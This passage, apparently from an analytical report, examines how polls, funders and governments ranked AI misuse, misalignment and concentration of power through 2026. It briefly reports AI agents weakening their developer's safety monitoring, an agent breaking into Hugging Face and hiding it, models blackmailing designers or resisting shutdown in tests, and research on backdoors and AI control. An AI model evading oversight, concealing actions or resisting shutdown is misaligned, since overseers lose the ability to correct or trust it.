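The polls that Politico, CBS News, the Economist and YouGov, Quinnipiac, and AP-NORC released in September and early October came out before Anthropic reported its agents' behaviour on 9 October and before OpenAI's disclosures of 20 October, so neither could have influenced them. The October poll by ABC News and its partners began on the day of Anthropic's report and ended a week before OpenAI's disclosures. Some of its respondents may have heard about Claude and the Philadelphia police, but the pollsters had no earlier answers to the same list to compare with theirs.

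The April restriction doesn't seem to have made Americans noticeably more worried about AI in general. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked its usual question from 22 to 28 June, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 50% a year earlier and 52% in 2023. The share who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years did rise, from 64% in August 2024 to 71%.

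Opinion was less stable in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI*, which reported that more people than in past years thought AI did more harm than good, even though 70% considered themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about it, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup, like Quinnipiac, asked people to weigh harm against good, while Pew asked them to weigh concern against excitement, and someone can decide that AI is harmful without becoming less excited by it.

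Party politics may have changed some opinions more than the incidents did. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the figures were 44% and 56%, while overall confidence stayed at about 46%. Democrats and Republicans saw the same technical progress, so that alone can't easily explain why they moved in opposite directions. The change of president is a more likely reason, though people in the two parties may also have followed different news.

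The September warnings are the most likely of the year's events to have affected the polls, because leading figures in the industry made them just before several of the polls. YouGov's report of quickly rising concern fits this. But the Medicare breach also became public that month, so it is hard to separate the effect of the warnings from that of an actual incident.

In September 2026, AI leaders were calling for a slowdown, and pollsters and reporters were describing the threat as rogue AI. Yet 52% of Quinnipiac's respondents still chose human users as the greater danger. The gap might have been even larger without the warnings. Perhaps respondents chose human users because people have much more experience of other people doing harm than of machines doing it by themselves.

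These polls covered the general public. The Delphi experts gave their last ratings in November 2025, and the attendees of the Summit on Existential Security answered in February 2026. Neither group had yet heard about the Mythos restriction, the Medicare breach or the agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring, so their rankings can't show how specialists responded to these events.

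## 2015 to 2026: How funders and governments divided their money

Funders announce grants far more often than pollsters repeat a question, so their spending might show changes in priorities that surveys miss. But spending is a poor guide to which risk a funder considers largest, because it mostly reflects where the funder thinks extra money would do the most good. It also depends on what the work costs. Experiments on large AI models need expensive computing, while a study of how coups happen may need only a few salaries.

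Funders also leave some work to others for reasons unrelated to the size of the risk. Coefficient Giving's main backer is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that Good Ventures passes over some outstanding opportunities, and that certain conservative groups working on AI policy may not suit it. Many grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one donor. If a group caps Good Ventures at about half of its budget, each dollar from another donor lets Good Ventures give roughly one more, so the foundation's spending can rise without any change in its view of the risk.

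### Two lists, counted three ways

Few grants carry a label saying which risk they address, and much of the work could reduce several. The AI Safety Fund, which leading AI developers and philanthropists set up in late 2023 with more than $10 million, shows how much this matters. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* includes these four projects:

| Recipient | Project | Risk it addresses |
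|---|---|---|
| Nemesys Insights | A benchmark and a study of "human uplift" (how much AI helps a person do something) | Misuse |
| SecureBio | Tests of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm | Misuse or misalignment |
| University of Illinois | Tests of the cybersecurity risks of agents that can operate a computer | Misuse or misalignment |
| University of Toronto | A study of how sanctions might regulate groups of AI systems | Closest to structural risk |

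The last column is a judgement, since the fund did not sort its grants this way. The two agent tests are the difficult cases. An agent that can break into a power company's network could do so for a criminal or in pursuit of a goal nobody gave it, and the test is the same either way. The division of the four grants depends on how one counts those two:

| Agent tests counted as | Misuse | Misalignment | Structural |
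|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Misalignment | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Half each | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Misalignment gets either nothing or half of the grants, and comes last or first, without a single grant changing.

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, a request for proposals from early 2025, listed 21 research areas. Eighteen are mainly about misalignment or about understanding AI systems well enough to detect it. The other three could count as either misalignment or misuse work: finding inputs that make a model misbehave, removing its knowledge of subjects such as virology, and testing whether it could hide dangerous abilities. Misalignment's share of the areas is 86% if all three count as misuse work, 93% if each counts as half, and 100% if all three count as misalignment work.

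Even the 86% figure applies only to this list. Open Philanthropy had a separate request for better tests of AI capabilities at the same time, and including that programme would again raise the problem of how to classify the tests. The number of research areas is also a poor measure of how the money was divided, because a single grant could be worth anything from $50,000 to $5 million.

### From the first grants to the collapse of FTX

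Open Philanthropy began supporting AI safety in 2015, the year of Elon Musk's $10 million donation. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, the field was in its early stages and the funder concentrated on building institutions and training people. This money is especially hard to divide between risks because a young researcher with a scholarship might go on to study misalignment, cyberattacks or neither.

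According to one reconstruction from published grants, Open Philanthropy spent $1.2 million on AI safety in 2015, $6.6 million in 2016 and $43 million in 2017. Most of the 2017 increase came from a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Open Philanthropy expected the main benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI rather than from the money, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. In 2019 Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. According to the same reconstruction, Open Philanthropy's annual spending on AI safety peaked at about $82 million in 2021.

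Open Philanthropy's stated reasons in these years were mainly the arguments Karnofsky made in 2016, when he ranked accidents above misuse because there was more to do about them. It could hardly have cited test results, because AI systems were not yet capable enough to show either danger.

A second large donor, the FTX Future Fund, appeared in February 2022. It was funded by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and gave at least $18.7 million in named grants to AI safety by August, and perhaps $32 million in all. In November the exchange collapsed, the fund closed, and some recipients had to give money back. This was one of the sharpest changes in the history of AI safety funding, and it was unrelated to anyone's opinion of AI.

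### Funders begin to cite tests

In 2025 Open Philanthropy issued a request for proposals offering roughly $40 million over five months, with more available if enough good applications arrived. It was concerned that AI systems might develop goals that conflict with those of their developers and users, and it called the reasons for expecting this "plausible (but not conclusive)". By then those reasons included evidence from real systems, such as findings that AI systems sometimes act strategically to avoid being turned off or retrained, and developers' failure to build models that reliably follow safety rules.

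The request combined these findings with an older argument that current methods work partly because AI systems cannot outsmart the people checking them, and may fail once they can. No test of a 2025 model could confirm or refute that. The findings made the danger easier to take seriously, but much of the case still depended on reasoning about future systems.

In October 2025 the same organisation asked other donors to join it, and also cited evidence about misuse. GPT-5 had reached OpenAI's own "High" threshold for biological and chemical misuse. Other models had secretly rewritten their code or tried to blackmail their designers in artificial tests. In a survey, specialists and superforecasters estimated that AI able to match top virologists on certain troubleshooting tests would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic fivefold by 2028. Models reached some of those abilities within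 months.

This evidence varies in strength. The GPT-5 threshold is about what a model can do, the blackmail happened in scenarios that researchers had constructed, and the fivefold increase is a forecast. Coefficient Giving was also trying to persuade people to give money, and would naturally choose alarming examples. Still, the appeal presented misuse and misalignment together without ranking them.

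Coefficient Giving also admitted that it had been slow to act on its own view that progress in AI was making technical safety research more productive, and said it was now trying to catch up. Better models give researchers more to experiment on, which is a reason to spend more on misalignment even if the danger has not grown. The rise in spending therefore doesn't necessarily show that the funder had become more afraid.

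Coefficient Giving thought the whole field was underfunded. It estimated that donors gave about $9 billion to $15 billion to fight climate change in 2023, around twenty times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies very roughly $450 million to $750 million for AI. Coefficient Giving also said it was "typically able" to offer new donors opportunities that it considered two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollars Good Ventures was spending on AI safety.

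Open Philanthropy's description of its AI programme changed slightly. In early 2025, it listed the dangers as misuse, accidents and drastic societal change. It described misuse as a severe risk, but it asked for work that would reduce accidents or help society prepare for advanced AI, and reducing misuse was not a stated aim. By March 2026 the list was misuse, accidents, loss of control "and other problems", according to a copy of the fund's page in Longterm Wiki's *Navigating Transformative AI*. Neither version named concentration of power. The organisation had renamed the programme in between, and Coefficient Giving said it expected to broaden its AI grantmaking over time.

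### Checking the estimates for 2026

In mid-2026, a bulletin for people seeking AI safety grants estimated how much each major funder was giving. For three of the funders, it gave precise-looking figures that their own publications only partly support.

| Funder | Estimate for 2025 | Estimate for 2026 | What the funder has published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Over $1 billion in 2025 across all causes, with no total for AI |
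| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | At least $1 billion over a year across several programmes, with no total for AI safety |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Up to $100 million a year in grants and investments, including animal welfare |

The $400 million for Coefficient Giving is the sum of published grants from two funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks more generally. It is plausible, at a little under 40% of everything the organisation gave that year. The $1 billion is harder to check. It would mean AI grants rose to two and a half times their previous level in a year and roughly equalled all of Coefficient Giving's 2025 spending. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) describes plans to "significantly scale our funding again", but the published summary gives no figure for AI.

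The increase has causes other than evidence about AI. Berger (2025) explained in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that Good Ventures' founders intend to give away their fortune, and that its spending was already approaching the level this required. A year later, Good Ventures was eager to give faster. Coefficient Giving had also more than doubled the money it directed from other donors, to over $200 million. Berger also mentioned that accelerating progress in AI had raised the stakes.

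#### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The zero in the table can refer only to AI safety, because the foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* records $40.5 million in grants to 208 American community organisations in December 2025. The $250 million for 2026 seems to be an extrapolation. By June the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", its name for work that helps society cope with AI's risks. These grants cover biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. The foundation has not said how it divides the money, so misalignment could receive most of it or very little.

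The foundation's list of priorities also grew. In March, Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* named three initial areas for AI resilience: young people, biosecurity and model safety. In June, Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* added cybersecurity. Zaremba wrote that AI was reshaping cybersecurity, and that important organisations with fewer resources would find it much harder to set up suitable defences in time. Between the two publications, Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, which may have influenced the choice, but Zaremba cited no particular test or incident.

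Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the clearest statement of a changed priority in any of these documents. He recalled that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving the technical problem of alignment. He still considered this critical, but now "only one part of the puzzle". He pointed out that societies had made fire and electricity safe with building codes, insulated wires and fire brigades, and he expected AI to need a similar range of protections. This argues for adding work on misuse, but it does not imply that misalignment has become less dangerous.

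#### Macroscopic Ventures and smaller donors

Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit, comes closest to making misuse a central purpose. EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* lists its aims as reducing existential risks from conflict, preventing catastrophic misuse by "malevolent or fanatical actors", and improving the welfare of AI systems. It also confirms the figure of about $30 million for 2025. The $100 million for 2026 is a maximum for all the organisation's work, and Impactpool's *Macroscopic Ventures*, a description on a jobs site, applies it to grants and investments together, including animal welfare. Few people would count some of the organisation's past investments, such as shares in Anthropic, as donations to AI safety.

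Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, is the most direct example of a funder responding to an ability that AI has already demonstrated. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* reports over $1 million in grants from the charity's catastrophic-risks fund and justifies them by saying that the risks "are no longer hypothetical". Its first example is Claude Mythos, an AI model that can break into computer networks by itself. The grants total far less than Coefficient Giving's.

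Much larger sums may come from wealth created by AI companies. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Berger expects this wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned stock-market listings. Most of that would go to other causes, but even 1% would give AI safety another $400 million a year, as much as Coefficient Giving's estimated AI grants in 2025. An increase in funding could then be due more to AI companies' share prices than to new evidence that their products are dangerous.

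Some safety groups already depend on a few such donors. Redwood Research, which develops ways to keep AI systems under control even if they try to resist, has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood to investigate. Redwood could do that because a donor had funded work on misalignment years before any such incident.

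### Little money for concentration of power

None of the largest AI safety funders publishes how much it spends on preventing a small group from using AI to take power. The 2026 summit attendees who wanted more effort on human takeover were asking to expand a small field, as 80,000 Hours had counted only one public round of grants for it.

The nearest large sum comes from Humanity AI, a coalition of American foundations outside the AI safety field. Its member the MacArthur Foundation says the coalition will drive more than $500 million in new investments over five years. The five areas it covers are democracy, education, work, the arts and security. If the coalition divided the money evenly, which it hasn't promised to do, democracy would get about $20 million a year.

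Humanity AI also means something different by power than people who worry about coups do. In September 2026 Humanity AI (2026) invited applications for $10 million in grants to support communities' "collective power to shape how AI is built, governed and used". The call covered education, labour, and the humanities and arts. A teachers' union that won a say over classroom software would spread power a little more widely, but it would not stop a president from acquiring a robot army. It would therefore be misleading to count either all or none of the $500 million as money for countering concentration of power.

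Some misalignment funding may also help prevent misuse. One favoured area in the 2025 request for proposals was research on "backdoors", hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model and that a trigger later activates. A method that detects backdoors might also detect the secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues described. A grant for this research would be counted as misalignment funding, although it could also make a coup harder.

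### Britain's institute changes its name

Governments began to spend heavily in 2023. Britain set aside £100 million for an AI taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute in November, and Canada, Australia and the United States later committed smaller sums. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute in a speech that covered AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks and the possibility of losing control of AI altogether. In explaining why it was needed, he quoted the one-sentence statement about extinction that AI experts had signed that May.

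In February 2025, under a new government, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Ministers said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications. Their examples were all forms of misuse, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government justified the change on grounds of national security and economic growth and did not point to new test results, so its stated reasons are better described as political than as based on evidence. The timing also suggests politics played a part, since Britain and the United States had declined to sign a joint declaration at an AI summit in Paris days earlier.

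The AI Security Institute's early grants under its new name fit the announcement. The institute said its Challenge Fund offered money for research in fields "such as cyber-attacks and AI misuse", and warned that criminals and others were trying to get past the safeguards on AI systems.

The institute continued to fund research on misalignment under its new name. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on keeping advanced AI under control, with an initial £15 million. OpenAI added $7.5 million in February 2026, as Business Today (2026) reported. By then the total exceeded £27 million, and the first round had paid for 60 projects in eight countries, according to Particle News. The Alignment Project was the largest of the institute's research funds.

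OpenAI explained its grant by arguing that companies are best placed to do alignment research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power, while independent researchers can explore a wider range of ideas. The grant is weak evidence of how much OpenAI worries about misalignment, because the company does most of its alignment work in-house and publishes no budget for it.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

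OpenAI had made a much larger commitment in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new "Superalignment" team. The team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI argued that superintelligence might arrive within the decade and that nobody knew how to steer it.

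The pledge covered a fifth of only the computing power OpenAI already had or had arranged to get. If the company's computing power later grew tenfold, it could have kept the promise while giving the team 2% of the total.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining researchers to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to "shiny products". Former staff told reporters that the team never received anything close to the promised 20%. The more likely reason is that alignment researchers were competing for scarce computing power with colleagues who were building products. OpenAI didn't say that misalignment had become less dangerous, and nobody had shown that it had.

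In September 2026, OpenAI made its largest public commitment against misuse, promising $1 billion through *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* to help protect essential services such as water and electricity from cyberattacks. That is more than 130 times its gift to the Alignment Project, but the two figures are not comparable. The $1 billion consists of subsidised access to OpenAI's own security tools, training, technical support and partnerships. The programme may therefore cost OpenAI far less than $1 billion, and it could win the company customers.

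OpenAI's stated reason was a forecast that attacks using AI would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months. It also had reasons to want good publicity. In July one of its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test and tried to hide what it had done, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. The July incident mainly involved misalignment, but the money OpenAI committed in September was for protection against attackers.

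In August, OpenAI responded to misalignment in another way, saying it was slowing the development of its models while it overhauled its research and training systems. Such a delay could cost a company competing to release the best model more than any grant in this field, but lists of donations don't include it.

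## What makes people change their rankings

People may change how they rank AI risks because they have learned something about the risks, or because one risk has been in the news. A result counts as evidence if it should change an informed person's estimate. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that current training methods often produce systems that evade oversight. She then reads that an agent has disabled its own monitoring, which she judges three times as likely if the methods have that flaw as if they don't. Her odds go from 1:4 to 3:4, so her estimate should rise to 43%. If ten newspapers then cover the same incident without adding information, her estimate shouldn't change. But someone who sees all ten stories may well end up more worried than someone who sees one.

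A single incident can provide evidence and draw attention. When OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring, researchers learned about how AI systems behave in use, and journalists got a striking headline. How much people learn from an incident also depends on what they already believed. A specialist who had seen models resist being switched off in laboratory tests would learn less from the disclosure than someone who thought software only did what people told it to.

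### What each explanation predicts

| | If evidence drives the change | If attention drives the change |
|---|---|---|
| Who moves first | People who follow the research | People who follow the news |
| Which fears rise | Fear of the risk that the evidence concerns | Many fears at once |
| How long it lasts | Until better evidence comes along | Until the coverage moves on |

This test can mislead. Specialists who expected a result have no reason to change their rankings when it arrives. Some evidence, such as a model's skill at hacking, bears on both misuse and misalignment. And news coverage doesn't always fade. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI jumped after ChatGPT's release and was still about as high three years later, but AI had stayed in the news throughout.

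### Headlines about extinction

Some critics of extinction warnings instead expect attention to one fear to reduce attention to others. In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, notes that the *Washington Post* ran a similar piece a week later.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this idea in three experiments with 10,800 people from an online panel, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants saw five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups saw headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in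 the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ between groups in content but not in style.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how big their impact would be. The table compares people who read the existential headlines with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so the last column uses their correction for multiple tests.

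| Rating | Experiment (2024) | Scale | Change | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
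| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in May. It did not recur in June, when the experiment was larger and every participant rated every kind of outcome. A rough calculation from the June figures suggests that any fall was at most about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. The headlines raised fear of existential harms but did not change their rank, since every group still rated immediate harms as more likely.

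The results only partly fit the prediction that attention raises many fears at once. In February, concern about immediate harm rose about two-thirds as much as concern about existential harm, but in June the effect on concern about immediate harm was weaker. Both times, the fear in the headlines rose most. A few headlines can also raise one specific fear, so such a rise doesn't reliably show that people have responded to evidence.

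The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the experiments to argue that fears about AI usually go together. That may be true of ratings, where people can express one worry without giving up another, but respondents to a forced-choice question have to choose between worries, and so does a funder with a fixed budget.

Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions within a single survey, so they cannot tell how long the effect lasted. Because the control group read nothing, some of the effect may come from reading any news about AI. They also did not compare misalignment with misuse. Their existential story was about AI escaping human control, but their immediate harms included both misuse, such as deepfakes, and job losses and biased decisions that nobody intended.

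A better experiment for that comparison would show one group a report of criminals using AI to attack a hospital, and another group a report of an AI agent attacking one without being told to. Researchers would ask both groups about both dangers right away and again a month later. If each report raised only the matching fear, and the rise lasted, people would seem to be learning from the details of the reports. If both reports raised both fears, but only briefly, any alarming story about AI might have had the same effect.

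### An hour of argument

A book event at Harvard in March 2026 shows how much the effect of an argument depends on what people already know. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes on why advanced AI could wipe out humanity, then spent about 50 minutes answering counterarguments from a moderator and questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares wrote with the moderator, gives the answers of 89 people who estimated the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment both before and after. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, but familiarity with the subject made a large difference:

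| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The least informed people changed their estimates most after the talk, which fits the pattern for attention but could also be a response to good arguments. The talk reported no new discovery, so the experts had probably weighed its arguments long before, while newcomers hearing a good argument for the first time had a reason to change their estimates. Whether informed people move first is therefore a useful sign only when the news is new to everyone.

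The audience had chosen to attend and may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. Only ten people called themselves experts, and just two of them changed their answers. Nobody surveyed the newcomers again to see whether they went back to their old estimates. The question also did not separate misalignment from other causes.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

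ChatGPT's release drew enormous attention to AI and let people see what it could do. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities about six months before the release, and asked 504 officials the same questions about six months after it.

Support for government regulation of AI rose significantly, especially among Republicans, but the officials' expectations of what AI would do between 2025 and 2050 did not change significantly on any question. Across the two surveys, 83% expected more surveillance, 69% expected more misinformation, and 56% expected a higher chance of war between great powers.

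Attention may have made regulation feel urgent without making the dangers seem worse. A more rational explanation is that officials may have learned in 2023 that AI was arriving sooner than expected, and so wanted rules sooner while predicting the same harms by 2050. The survey could also have missed smaller changes in expectations, because each official saw only some of the questions about harms. It did not ask about AI takeover, so it provides no evidence on whether the officials' view of misalignment changed.

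### Eight weeks of debate

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether informed people change their minds when they hear each other's arguments. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes how 11 sceptics and 11 worried experts worked together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other effective altruists had recommended the worried experts.

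The sceptics' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried experts' fell from 25% to 20%. The worried experts' median was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. Many participants said that something other than the debate had changed their estimates.

Lack of effort is unlikely to explain why the two groups held to their views. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried expert spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Such stubbornness is not unique to AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34% described a change, 24% described none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

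The two sides agreed on some important points. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried experts a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. They disagreed most about timing. The median worried expert expected AI to replace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

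They also still disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements rested on different starting assumptions. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theory. The worried experts reasoned from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

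Participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Sceptics said that theory had not swayed them but a real demonstration would, while the worried experts would worry somewhat less if years passed without one. Even so, participants' forecasts implied that answering one of the top questions would narrow a gap of nearly 23 points by only about 1.2.

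The debate only weakly supports the idea that informed people wait for evidence, because the sceptics only predicted that evidence would change their minds, and people may be wrong about what would persuade them. By late 2026 agents had broken into computer systems and weakened their own monitoring, which is closer to the evidence the sceptics said they would need than anything they had seen in 2023. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether their predictions were right.

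Another good predictor for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds. Following well-informed colleagues can be sensible, but it could also spread their mistakes through a whole field, and it makes agreement among specialists harder to interpret. If three respected researchers respond to new evidence and thirty colleagues follow them, a survey would record 33 changed minds, although only three people had judged the evidence independently.

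### Two reasons to put misuse first

The debaters were estimating total risk rather than dividing it between causes. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) gives more insight into why some people think the real danger is misuse. It analysed the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, many of them academics or technology executives. Two AI models independently broke each guest's argument into steps, and a third reconciled the results. The researchers then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for the first step where their reasoning differed.

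On extinction, about 37% of these splits were over cause and effect, such as whether greater intelligence makes a system harder to control, 27% were over forecasts, and only about 1% were over values. After the researchers added more episodes, disputes still began with cause and effect more often, and with values less often, than each type's share of all steps would suggest. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they checked the arguments against AI-written summaries of the interviews and could have missed mistakes in those summaries.

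Eight guests argued that the risk came from misuse rather than from AI itself. They reasoned that AI systems are tools with no will of their own, so any harm must start with a human decision, such as using AI for surveillance or weapons. Truong and colleagues classed this as an optimistic view, because it was a reason not to fear AI as a threat to humanity's existence.

Other guests feared deliberate harm but were pessimists. Seven thought that a few organisations or states could use AI to control whole populations, perhaps permanently, and three thought it would make it easier for people to cause mass destruction if they wanted to. Pessimists could fear both these harms and misaligned AI.

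So two people can both rank misuse first for nearly opposite reasons, as these invented estimates of the chance of a catastrophe show:

| | Misuse | Misalignment | Misuse's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic who sees AI as a tool | 1% | 0% | 100% |
| Pessimist who fears both | 15% | 10% | 60% |

If a survey asks for conditional probabilities, the sceptic gives misuse a much larger share than the pessimist does, despite thinking any AI catastrophe far less likely. If many sceptics joined a survey like this, misuse would rise in the ranking even though the average respondent would be less afraid of it.

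New evidence should also affect the two people differently. A convincing case of an AI system pursuing its own goals would undermine the sceptic's main premise, but the pessimist would learn little from it. Truong and colleagues doubt that evidence can do much to settle whether the danger lies in misuse or in AI itself, because the two sides start from different views of how the world works. That may be too strong, since an agent that breaks into a government portal unprompted counts against the view that AI only does what people direct it to do, although a determined sceptic could still blame the engineer who wrote its instructions.

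The podcast's guests are not a representative sample, and about 88% of them were men. The catalogue of arguments also combines interviews from 2018 onwards, so it can't show whether the view of AI as a mere tool has become rarer.

### New people and new lists

A field's rankings can also change because its membership changes, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 70 of a field's 100 researchers rank misalignment first. If 300 newcomers join and 40% of them rank it first, the share for the whole field falls from 70% to 47.5%. Journalists might mistake this for experts losing interest in misalignment.

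Experts in different fields can give very different estimates of AI risk. According to Astral Codex Ten, a survey of AI experts from 2012 to 2014 found that those in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the risk of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while those in ordinary technical research put it at around 7%.

Specialists also tend to rank risks near their own work higher, but this had a smaller effect in the 2020 survey of AI safety researchers. Policy specialists' estimates for misuse seem to have been only about five points higher than technical researchers', so raising the share of policy specialists from a third to two-thirds would lift the average by less than two points. Studying a danger may persuade people that it is more serious than they thought, or people may choose to work on the danger they already consider worst, in which case their rankings have not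 changed.

Changing the list of options can also change the rankings, for example if a new option for concentration of power draws answers away from misuse.

Researchers can check whether new respondents or new answer options caused a shift in rankings by surveying some of the earlier respondents again and giving a random half of them the old list. If the answers from that half also changed, neither could be the cause of that change.
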